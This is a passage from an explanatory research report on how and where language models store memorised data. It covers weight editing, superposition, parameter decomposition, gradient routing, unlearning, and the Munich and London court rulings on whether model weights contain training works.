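| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. The rise from 19.04 to 22.84 equals about 0.18 nats per token. That is a considerable increase, given that under the scaling formula only about 0.08 nats of Chinchilla's loss come from its limited size. The singular-value edit did about as well as the curvature edit on this model, so the curvature edit's success is only weak evidence for the curvature explanation. On the model with 1 billion parameters, the curvature edit was clearly better at removing quotations, leaving 27.7% intact compared with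 39.6% for the singular-value edit.

The curvature edit affected some abilities much more than others. After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores were 95% to 106% of the originals on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions whose answers were in the prompt. They fell to 74% to 86% on questions that required recalling facts, and to 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall fell most for rare kinds of facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed.

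The researchers also edited a vision transformer trained on images with 10% of them mislabelled. After the edit, the model gave 3.5% of the wrong labels it had memorised, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Editing the first and last layers worked best for this model.

If curvature does separate memorisation from general ability, the noisy-weight measure of information may undercount memorised text. It assigns few bits to weights that can vary without raising the average loss much, but those weights may contain many memorised passages that each have almost no effect on the average. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that their edit fully erases this text, which may resurface after further training. They also caution that flat directions could contain precise mechanisms for arithmetic instead of memorised answers.

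The explanation depends on measuring curvature with respect to the weights. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) instead measured how sharply the loss of image generators curves when the input changes, and found that this did not reflect how often a model copied a particular training image.

### Why the studies point to different layers

The experiments on memorised examples agree that memorisation involves more than one layer, and that a small, well-chosen intervention can disrupt it while leaving most other abilities intact. They disagree about which layers matter most. Gradient analyses suggest the lower layers in GPT-Neo and Pythia, while Merullo and colleagues got their best results in the upper layers of OLMo-2. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), which studied 12 language classification tasks, suggests that researchers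 disagree about layers partly because they use different experiments and definitions of memorisation.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes that early layers identify the memorised text and later ones turn it into output. Noise severely disrupted the models' internal states in early layers, but later layers partly repaired them. The probability of the correct token then rose sharply in the late layers, for both memorised and other text. This could reconcile some of the findings, but late layers probably do more than produce output. In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text.

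Training may also change which layers a model relies on. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning and linked its recall of leaked test questions to layers 18 to 22. Manipulating these layers affected performance on the leaked questions but not on a test that had not leaked. Keeping the changes in only one part of these layers did not preserve the model's performance. Reinforcement learning may have changed how the model retrieved answers it had already stored, so this result doesn't show that pretraining stored them in those layers.

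It is equally uncertain whether attention or MLP blocks matter more, partly because many researchers examine only one of them. Hase and colleagues traced only MLP blocks, and Merullo and colleagues edited only those. The theorem about associative memories allows facts to be in either.

The comparison with BalancedSubnet gives some evidence that these interventions often disable shared mechanisms instead of individual records. Merullo and colleagues trained BalancedSubnet on half of their memorised passages and tested it on the other half. It stopped the model from reciting 94% of the test passages, and the edited model mostly wrote nonsense in their place. If each passage depended only on its own weights, switching off the weights for one half should have left the model able to recite most of the other half.

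## Can the parameters be separated into parts with distinct functions?

Developers build a network from neurons, attention heads and layers, but training doesn't have to give each of these a single function. This may be one reason why searches for where a network stores facts and memorised passages point to different places. Some researchers therefore identify a network's parts from how it behaves. The main difficulty is that a network can use the same neurons and weights for many unrelated things.

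### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a vector with two entries would have room for two features. But it can hold three if their directions are spaced evenly around a circle:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

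The overlap between any two of these directions is their dot product, −0.5. The features can be read back by taking the dot product of the vector with each direction and using ReLU to set negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, the vector is (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ReLU gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the recovered value of each is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and all three recovered values are 0.

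This is a small case of superposition, which works well when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one.

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. Their model compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector Wx and tries to reconstruct the list:

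x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. With five features and two dimensions, the columns often form a regular pentagon if the features are rare enough. Neighbouring directions then overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. A negative bias b can remove this positive overlap, but ReLU alone doesn't. "Toy Models of Superposition" uses another toy model to show that a network can also compute with features in superposition, not just store them. Liu and colleagues use the overlaps between feature directions to explain scaling laws.

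### When the features are training examples

Elhage and colleagues gave their model unlimited data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the same kind of model on limited datasets. Each example contained about ten of 10,000 possible features on average, and the model had to compress each one into two dimensions.

With a small dataset, the directions of the features looked disorderly, but the compressed training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example. The model had put the examples themselves in superposition. This is possible because two random examples share a feature only about 1% of the time, so they are nearly at right angles and the model can treat each one as a feature. With a large dataset, the model represented five general features as a pentagon and mostly ignored the other 9,995. With datasets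 of intermediate size, the geometry was hard to interpret, and the loss on new examples rose before it fell as the dataset grew.

Adam Jermyn, who replicated the experiment, found that the change to general features came once the dataset contained each feature roughly ten times, regardless of the strength of weight decay. He also repeated a single example in a dataset of 30,000. Two or three copies made no difference, but with five copies the example got its own direction and displaced one of the five general features. This resembles the way language models memorise repeated text, though Henighan and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to real models.

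### Splitting activations and splitting parameters

The most common tool for finding features in superposition is the sparse autoencoder. It takes an activation vector h from inside a trained model and rewrites it as a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero:

z = ReLU(Ah + c), with h ≈ Dz + d

Researchers train A, c, D and d to reconstruct h accurately while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each column of D is a candidate direction for a feature. In the three-feature example, a sparse autoencoder with three entries in z could recover all three directions from the two-dimensional vectors. A related tool, the transcoder, uses a similar list of mostly zero entries to predict an MLP block's output from its input.

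These methods divide up a network's activations, the signals that pass through it, but training changes its parameters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) adds that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with significant errors and don't seem to find a single correct set of features. For example, a larger autoencoder may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. Braun and colleagues therefore divide the parameters directly.

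### Writing the weights as a sum

Let θ be the list of all the network's parameters. Parameter decomposition looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each a list of the same length, that meet three conditions:

- They add up to θ.
- Only a few of them are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible.

A component can involve many weights in several layers, and different components can share weights. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. They argue that a single direction in parameter space implements this fact, even if it depends on neurons in several layers. Changing the weights along this direction would alter the output only when the network uses the fact.

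In the three-feature model, the matrix W has columns f₁, f₂ and f₃, so it splits naturally into a sum of three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. If only the first feature is present, the first matrix alone gives the same output as W. Standard methods, such as singular value decomposition, can't find this split because they return at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

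Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with random components and adjusts them by gradient descent. For each input x, it estimates from gradients how much each component affects the output, and adds up only the k most important ones to get a reduced set of parameters κ(x). It then minimises three losses together:

- faithfulness: the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + …
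- minimality: the difference between the network's output with θ and its output with κ(x)
- simplicity: the sum of λ^p over the active components, where the λ are the singular values of their matrices and p is between 0 and 1

The simplicity loss favours components with few singular values. With p = ½, a matrix with one singular value of 4 has a loss of 2, while a matrix with four singular values of 1 has a loss of 4.

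### Removing components in any combination

APD is expensive because every component is as large as the whole network. It also requires the researcher to choose k, the number of active components, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, changed both. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of outer products:

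W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each of these pieces reads one direction v in its input and writes one direction u to its output. In a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, specifying a piece takes only 3,840 numbers. Researchers can later group pieces that are active together into larger components.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a small network that learns to predict how much each piece matters for a given input. This importance, g, runs from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each piece by

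m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. SPD trains the pieces and the importances so that the output stays the same under these random changes, with a penalty that keeps the importances low.

The random strengths matter because some pieces may cancel each other out. If one piece raises a score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both appear unnecessary. Removing only one changes the output, which shows that they are in use.

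Random changes can still miss the combinations of strengths that disturb the output most. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced VPD, which adds an adversary that searches for these combinations and trains the pieces to withstand them as well. VPD also penalises pieces that are active too often, because two unrelated pieces that share an output direction can merge into one: uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ.

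### Tests with known answers

In the toy models of superposition, the correct components are the columns of W. The table compares them with the components that each method found. A direction score of 1 means the found components point in the correct direction, and a length ratio of 1 means they have the correct length.

| Toy model | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
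| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that had learned to compute 100 simple functions, so each neuron had to contribute to several. APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components but kept those for the active inputs, the output hardly changed. But some components also contained part of a second function. APD still worked when the neurons were divided between two layers, though less cleanly. It did not work well with more than two layers, whereas SPD worked with three.

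These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew the correct answer and could adjust the settings until they got it. For a language model, nobody has a correct answer to compare the results with.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

The largest language model that anyone seems to have decomposed as a whole by late 2026 is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, nearly 800 times fewer than the largest model in Grosse and colleagues' study of influence functions. It was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to split all its weight matrices except the embedding table, about 28 million parameters in total.

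The decomposition allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 were used regularly. On average, 205 of these were active at each token position. The first and last layers had 3,709 and 3,472 pieces in use, and the two middle layers had 848 and 1,943. Pieces can differ greatly in what they do, so these counts don't show how much information each layer holds.

Many pieces had a recognisable role. One responded to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and several to the first character of an emoticon. In the attention blocks, most of the pieces that determine where the model attends were spread over several heads. For example, removing a single piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads. Disabling one head may therefore remove parts of many mechanisms without removing any of them completely.

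The researchers also edited one of the emoticon pieces so that it wrote the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case. Still, editing one piece changed the model's behavior predictably, without further training.

The decomposition is far from exact. When only the pieces marked as important for each token were active, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary could also still break the model by changing supposedly unimportant pieces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete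 robustness, because an adversary can combine tiny amounts of noise from many unused pieces. They don't have a satisfying rule for how much robustness is enough.

### Would another run find the same parts?

For the network with 50 neurons, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, one for each function, while SPD found a single component made of 50 pieces that were always active together. The SPD paper suggests that APD was wrong because its k was badly chosen. This is plausible, since SPD reproduced the network's computations more accurately, but SPD has a similar weakness. When its penalty on importance was too strong, it also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per function. The error in the network's output rose when this happened, a warning sign that researchers can use even when they don't know the right answer.

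VPD seems less sensitive to one important setting, the number of pieces available. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied this from half to four times the usual number, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time (by a slightly different count from the one above), but the number of features in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the space available. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep splitting its pieces just because it has room.

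But the pieces themselves changed from run to run. The researchers matched each piece in one run with the most similar piece in another run that used a different random seed. The average similarity was only 0.28, where 1 means identical and untrained pieces scored 0.01. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent. When only output directions were compared, their average similarities were between 0.61 and 0.81, while VPD scored 0.48.

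Some variation between runs is harmless because, if a network always uses a whole matrix, there are many equally good ways to split it, and only the sum of the pieces matters. Grouping the pieces into larger components should then make the runs agree, but it raised their similarity only to 0.32. This result is inconclusive because the grouping method was not carefully tuned.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that there may be many equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. They care more that the parts reflect the network's real computation than that every run finds the same parts. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand or edit a model, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know where a fact is stored, because the location would depend on the decomposition run as well as on the model. This problem is separate from the symmetries of the weights,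 since all these runs used the same trained network.

### Do the parts correspond to training data?

One could easily construct a false map from training examples to parameters. For each example, one could invent a component that produces the right output and mark it as important only for that example. One more component, never marked as important, could then make the total equal the network's parameters, θ. Only one component would be necessary for each input, but the components would contain no information about how the network works.

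Bushnaq and colleagues use this case to explain why unimportant components must be removable in any combination. In the false map, switching on the components for other examples would ruin the output, so the map fails this test. They intend real components to represent general mechanisms that the network reuses, which are normally learned from many examples.

There should be an exception when the network has memorised its data. In Henighan and colleagues' small-data models, the training examples x₁, x₂, … are nearly at right angles, and the model compresses them to h₁, h₂, …. If weight decay has removed everything else from W, then approximately

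W = h₁x₁ᵀ + h₂x₂ᵀ + …

This is an associative memory with one piece for each training example, so decomposing it could recover the examples themselves. With a large dataset, the pieces would instead be general features, and no piece would belong to a particular example.

A language model presumably contains both kinds of information, and the decomposition could easily miss the memorised part. At 2 bits per parameter, 28 million parameters could hold about 1.7 million ten-digit telephone numbers, or 170 for each of the 9,972 pieces. If the model had memorised anywhere near that many items, most would have to share pieces or remain in the part of the weights that the pieces leave out. Omitting that part raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, but it could still hold memorised items, because a rarely used telephone number has almost no effect on the average loss. The researchers also counted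 a piece as in use only if its average importance was above one in a million, so a piece needed only for a single rare passage wouldn't count.

They propose a more direct way to connect pieces to data, which is to compare each training gradient with the pieces. For a token with input a and error signal δ at some matrix, the slope of the loss with respect to the strength of a piece uvᵀ is

(u · δ)(v · a)

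A token therefore changes the strength of a piece if its input matches what the piece reads and its error matches what the piece writes. Adding up these changes over training could show which text strengthened which piece. But the pieces overlap, so the changes assigned to them may not add up to the whole update, and pieces found in the finished model may not have existed during much of training. For now, this method is a suggestion for future research.

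### Assumptions without a formal basis

Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability researchers rely on and that still need a formal basis. Linear representability means that features correspond to directions in activation space. Locality means that features and mechanisms are located in particular subsets of a model's components. Sparsity means that each feature or mechanism matters for only a small share of inputs. Compositionality means that complex computations consist of simpler modules. Simon and colleagues hope that a theory of learning will show how these assumptions follow from the training process and the data, or where they fail.

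Parameter decomposition weakens the assumption of locality, because a component can spread over many neurons, heads and layers. But it depends heavily on sparsity. If a network used all its machinery on every input, the best decomposition would be a single component equal to the whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that typical networks aren't like this. Their figure of 205 active pieces per token gives some support, but the method rewards using few pieces, and the loss is higher when only those pieces are active, so the rest of the network was still contributing.

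## Can developers choose where data is stored, or remove it afterwards?

A developer can decide before training which parameters a certain kind of text may change. This avoids part of the difficulty of searching a finished model for a fact, which training could have stored anywhere. If zeroing the chosen parameters removes the knowledge without harming the model's other abilities, the knowledge was stored where the developer intended. Removing data from a model trained in the ordinary way is a harder test of whether developers know where it is stored, because they didn't choose its location.

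### Routing the gradients

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) changes only the step that calculates gradients. Every prediction still uses the whole network, but during the backward pass a mask multiplies the gradient by a number that depends on the example, usually 1 or 0. Developers can therefore make chosen data update only a chosen region. In the toy network a × b × x, the first example normally changes both a and b. With a mask of 0 on a, it changes only b, from 0.4 to 0.44. The size of that change still depends on the value of a, so even when training updates one weight alone, it adjusts that weight to work with the others.

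Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradient from that prediction through only one entry of the internal vector in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had applied this restriction only to "California".

This effect is called absorption. Routing some of the data creates features in the chosen region that are also useful for related text. Those features lower the error on unlabelled text, so the rest of the network has less left to learn.

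Absorption matters because developers can't label everything. To test it, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They routed selected tokens in the forest stories to extra neurons, deleted those neurons after training, and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories. When only some of the forest stories had labels, routing removed more knowledge of forest stories than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did. The advantage remained after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. When all the forest stories had labels, the filtered model resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

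In the study's largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model depended on them for more than virology. After some fine-tuning on web text and retraining on two virology examples, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. The model had therefore lost some ability specific to virology, but much less than the initial increase of 1.69 suggests.

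### Keeping the rest of the network independent

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this dependence with selective gradient masking. Text with the target label runs through the whole network but changes only the dedicated weights. Text confidently labelled as something else runs with the dedicated weights switched off, so the other weights learn to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual.

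Researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and dedicated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer to biology. They then zeroed these weights and compared the result with models trained on filtered data. At any given level of general ability, the model with zeroed weights was worse at biology, even when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Articles on other topics contain some biology, and the dedicated weights had apparently absorbed part of it. The method also slightly raised the loss on general text, by about as much as 5% or 6% less training would.

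To measure the effect of missed labels, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so 144 million Spanish tokens could change any weight. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights. This share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from ordinary biology, and all these models are tiny by current standards.

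*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method that adds several small modules to every MLP block, one for each restricted subject. A developer can switch each module on or off for different users. In a model with 800 million parameters, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each alongside 16 billion tokens of general text. Switching off a module gave much the same result as training a separate model without that subject, and one training run replaced five. GRAM continued to match data filtering closely as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When only part of the data had labels, GRAM removed the subjects far better than filtering did.

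The modules did not hold everything the model learned from the restricted text, though. In the 800-million-parameter model, about half of the batches on restricted subjects also updated the shared weights. Roland and colleagues allow this because it makes the model better at those subjects when the modules are on, even though it makes the separation less complete.

Much of a model's ability to predict text on one subject also comes from training on other subjects. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss. On stories about deadlines, a model with its module for those stories switched off scored 0.61, and a model that had never seen such stories scored 0.65. Most of what is needed to predict a deadline story can be learned from stories about other things. Wherever developers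 chose to store it, they could not remove it without damaging the model's performance on other stories.

### Sinks for memorised passages

Developers may want to stop a model from reciting a passage but keep what it learned about language from that passage. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tried plain gradient masking, in which repeated stories changed only a set of "memorisation neurons" and all other stories changed only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, because most of its neurons never learned from the repeated stories. Removing the memorisation neurons also did more harm the longer training had lasted, because the other neurons had trained with them active and adjusted to them. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that this adjustment occurs in a two-layer linear network.

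The small downside that Shilov and colleagues report does not necessarily conflict with this, because their method switches the dedicated weights off for some of the other text, which should prevent much of this adjustment. They also removed a whole subject, so they did not need to keep general lessons from the routed text.

In Ghosal and colleagues' own solution, every story updates a shared set of neurons. Each story also has an identifier that switches on the same subset of additional "sink" neurons whenever the story appears. Many stories reinforce the general patterns in the shared neurons, but other stories tend to overwrite the details of any single story there. The details last longer in the sink neurons because fewer stories share them.

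In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, while performance on new stories stayed about as good as with ordinary training. So the sinks held a large part of the memorised detail, but up to half of the advantage on repeated stories remained in the shared neurons. In smaller models, the method worked when 10% of the identifiers were wrong but isolated memorisation less well at 50%.

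### Models with a lookup table

A developer can also build a separate memory into the architecture and let training determine what it stores. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) added up to 128 billion parameters of trainable keys and values to language models, which use only a few of these keys and values for each token. The models improved most on factual tasks.

*Engram*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University, uses a simpler kind of lookup. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works:

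1. At each position, take the last two tokens and the last three tokens.
2. Use fixed formulas to turn each of these short phrases into row numbers in a large table.
3. Fetch the vectors stored in those rows.
4. Compare them with the model's current internal state, and reduce their strength if they don't fit the context.
5. Add the result to the internal state.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the table. When they switched the table off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. This suggests that much of the model's factual knowledge was stored in the table. But the model had never run without the table during training, so some of the drop may come from the same dependence that Cloud and colleagues saw when they deleted their virology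 neurons. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this difference between training and testing, and therefore focus on the two kinds of test with the clearest results.

A mixture-of-experts model of the same size but without a table scored 48.8% on the trivia test TriviaQA, and the model with a table scored 50.7%. An ordinary network can evidently store most of the same facts without a table. The gain on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, was larger, from 50.9% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the processing that the table saves. In an example they cite, an ordinary model needs about six layers to assemble the meaning of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its separate words. They also found that the internal states at layer 5 of the model with a table were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the model without one.

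The table can't replace the rest of the network. In smaller models, the loss was lowest when the table got 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for a given token, and rose again when it got much more. The table suits local, fixed knowledge, such as names and stock phrases.

In this part of the model, the row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a developer can work out before training exactly which rows "Princess of Wales" will use. But unrelated phrases can share a row, and every document that contains the phrase updates the same rows. Clearing them would therefore remove some information about the phrase, not the contribution of one document. The same documents also update the ordinary weights, where a developer can't look up a phrase's location in this way.

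### Deleting one example exactly

Linear regression allows exact deletion. If the data determine the weights uniquely, the weights that minimise the squared error are

w = A⁻¹b, where A = x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ and b = y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ

Deleting example j subtracts one term from each sum. A standard identity for the inverse of a matrix after such a subtraction, the Sherman–Morrison formula, then gives the new weights directly:

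new w = w − A⁻¹xⱼ × (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)/(1 − hⱼ), with hⱼ = xⱼᵀA⁻¹xⱼ

The number hⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the example's own answer affects the model's prediction for it. Take the earlier model that learned the average of ten numbers. The average was 5, and one of the numbers was 14. Every input is 1, so A = 10 and h = 0.1, and the formula gives

5 − (1/10) × 9/0.9 = 4

which is the average of the other nine. The influence function gave a change of −0.9 instead of −1 because it leaves out the division by 1 − h. If h = 1, as in the earlier example with two points and two weights, the remaining data no longer determine the weights, and the result depends on where training started.

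This works because the data affect the solution only through two sums, and the order of the examples doesn't matter. A deep network has neither property, because each example's update depends on the ones before it. If the toy network is trained on its first example and then its second, subtracting the first update afterwards leaves the parameter a at 0.547, but training on the second example alone gives 0.548.

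The error is small after two steps, but real training takes many thousands, and each one carries the difference forward. Nobody knows a general shortcut that gives the exact result, so a developer has to go back to the last saved copy of the weights from before the example appeared and repeat the training from there without it. For an example from early in pretraining, that means repeating nearly the whole run.

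Developers can reduce the computation needed for exact deletion if they plan for it. Cloud and colleagues describe a 2021 method, SISA, that divides the dataset among several independent models and combines their predictions. Each example affects only one model, so if the data is split into ten equal parts, deleting an example requires retraining at most a tenth of the system. However, each model then learns from only a tenth of the data.

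### Does deleted knowledge come back?

Most unlearning methods for language models are approximate. They train the finished model further so that it answers differently about the unwanted data but behaves as before on everything else. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this often hides knowledge without erasing it.

Fine-tuning can teach biology to any model, so testing for removal requires comparing how quickly the treated model relearns it with how quickly a model that never had the knowledge learns it. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, models trained on filtered data needed 325 to 350 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text to reach the biology loss of an unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method that scrambles internal representations of the target text, needed only 50 steps, so most of its knowledge must still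 have been there. The model with selective gradient masking needed 350, as many as the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. Roland and colleagues also found that knowledge was harder to restore by fine-tuning after removing a module than after unlearning.

Shilov and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can restore suppressed information. This is stronger evidence because unrelated data can't teach the model the missing facts.

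In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning methods change the weights that store the data being removed. Nobody knows which weights these are in an ordinary model, so they limited which weights the data could change during training. They continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included phone numbers, email addresses and other details of invented people. The people were in six groups, and each group's text could change only its own randomly scattered 5% of the weights in most of the network. All other text could change any weight.

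The models learned many of these details and performed about as well as before on general tests. Almost any large enough set of weights seems able to store them, which supports the earlier argument from symmetry that the data alone don't determine where they are stored. A classifier that looked for differences between the weights did barely better than guessing at finding the locations afterwards.

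Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from revealing the details, but the weights they changed had little to do with where the details were, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, the method erased the details much more thoroughly and resisted the same attacks. Knowing which weights changed therefore helps with removal, even though causal tracing, which follows signals rather than weights, barely predicted where edits to single facts would work.

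Their models are artificial in that ordinary training wouldn't confine a person's details to a random 5% of the weights. The methods might therefore be more precise when the location results from ordinary training.

Developers can also act earlier, during pretraining. *DETER* (2026) describes combining filtering with updates that push the model away from medical text, in models with up to about 1 billion parameters. Any medical document that the classifier misses still stays in the ordinary training data. None of these methods prevents a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

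### What two courts decided about weights

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. The courts had different evidence and answered different questions, although news reports presented the outcomes as opposites.

In Munich, the music rights organisation GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. The court largely agreed, but it dismissed a claim that attributing altered lyrics to the authors violated their personality rights.

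The court inferred from the models' output that their weights contained the lyrics. As TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* explains, it reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex, and the output too similar, for coincidence. No one had to point to a stored copy, because under German law it is enough that someone can make the work perceptible again with suitable tools, even if this succeeds only with some probability. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, adds that the exception for text and data mining covered the copies made to prepare the training data but not the training of the model itself.

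The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, it accepted that data is hard to remove from a trained model but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. An output filter might stop the chatbot from reciting the lyrics, but it would leave them in the weights, which the court also counted as infringement. OpenAI announced an appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

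The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. There was evidence that Stability had trained the model on Getty's pictures, but probably in the United States. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't link the training to the UK. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Getty's main remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK.

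William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty called the model's weights an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty did not argue that the model stored its pictures. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that it must at some point have contained or stored a copy of the work. Wiggin (2025) quotes her conclusion that exposure to the pictures altered the weights, but that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal as pending.

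The two rulings don't necessarily conflict about the technology. A model too small to hold its whole training set still has ample room for nine authors' lyrics, so some works can be in the weights while most are not. The Munich court had long passages of matching text as evidence, while nobody claimed before the London court that Getty's pictures could be recovered from the weights. The London judge's description would be wrong if it meant that no model ever stores its training data, because experiments have recovered training images from weights. It is compatible with the Munich ruling if it is read as a finding about Getty's pictures in Stable Diffusion.

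The German test is whether someone can get the work back out of the model, which an experimenter can check without knowing where the model stores it. The London test was instead whether the imported model was a copy, which required the model to have stored a copy of the work. Evidence that Stable Diffusion could reproduce particular Getty photographs might have satisfied both tests, but the London court did not have to decide whether recoverable information spread over millions of weights counts as a stored copy.
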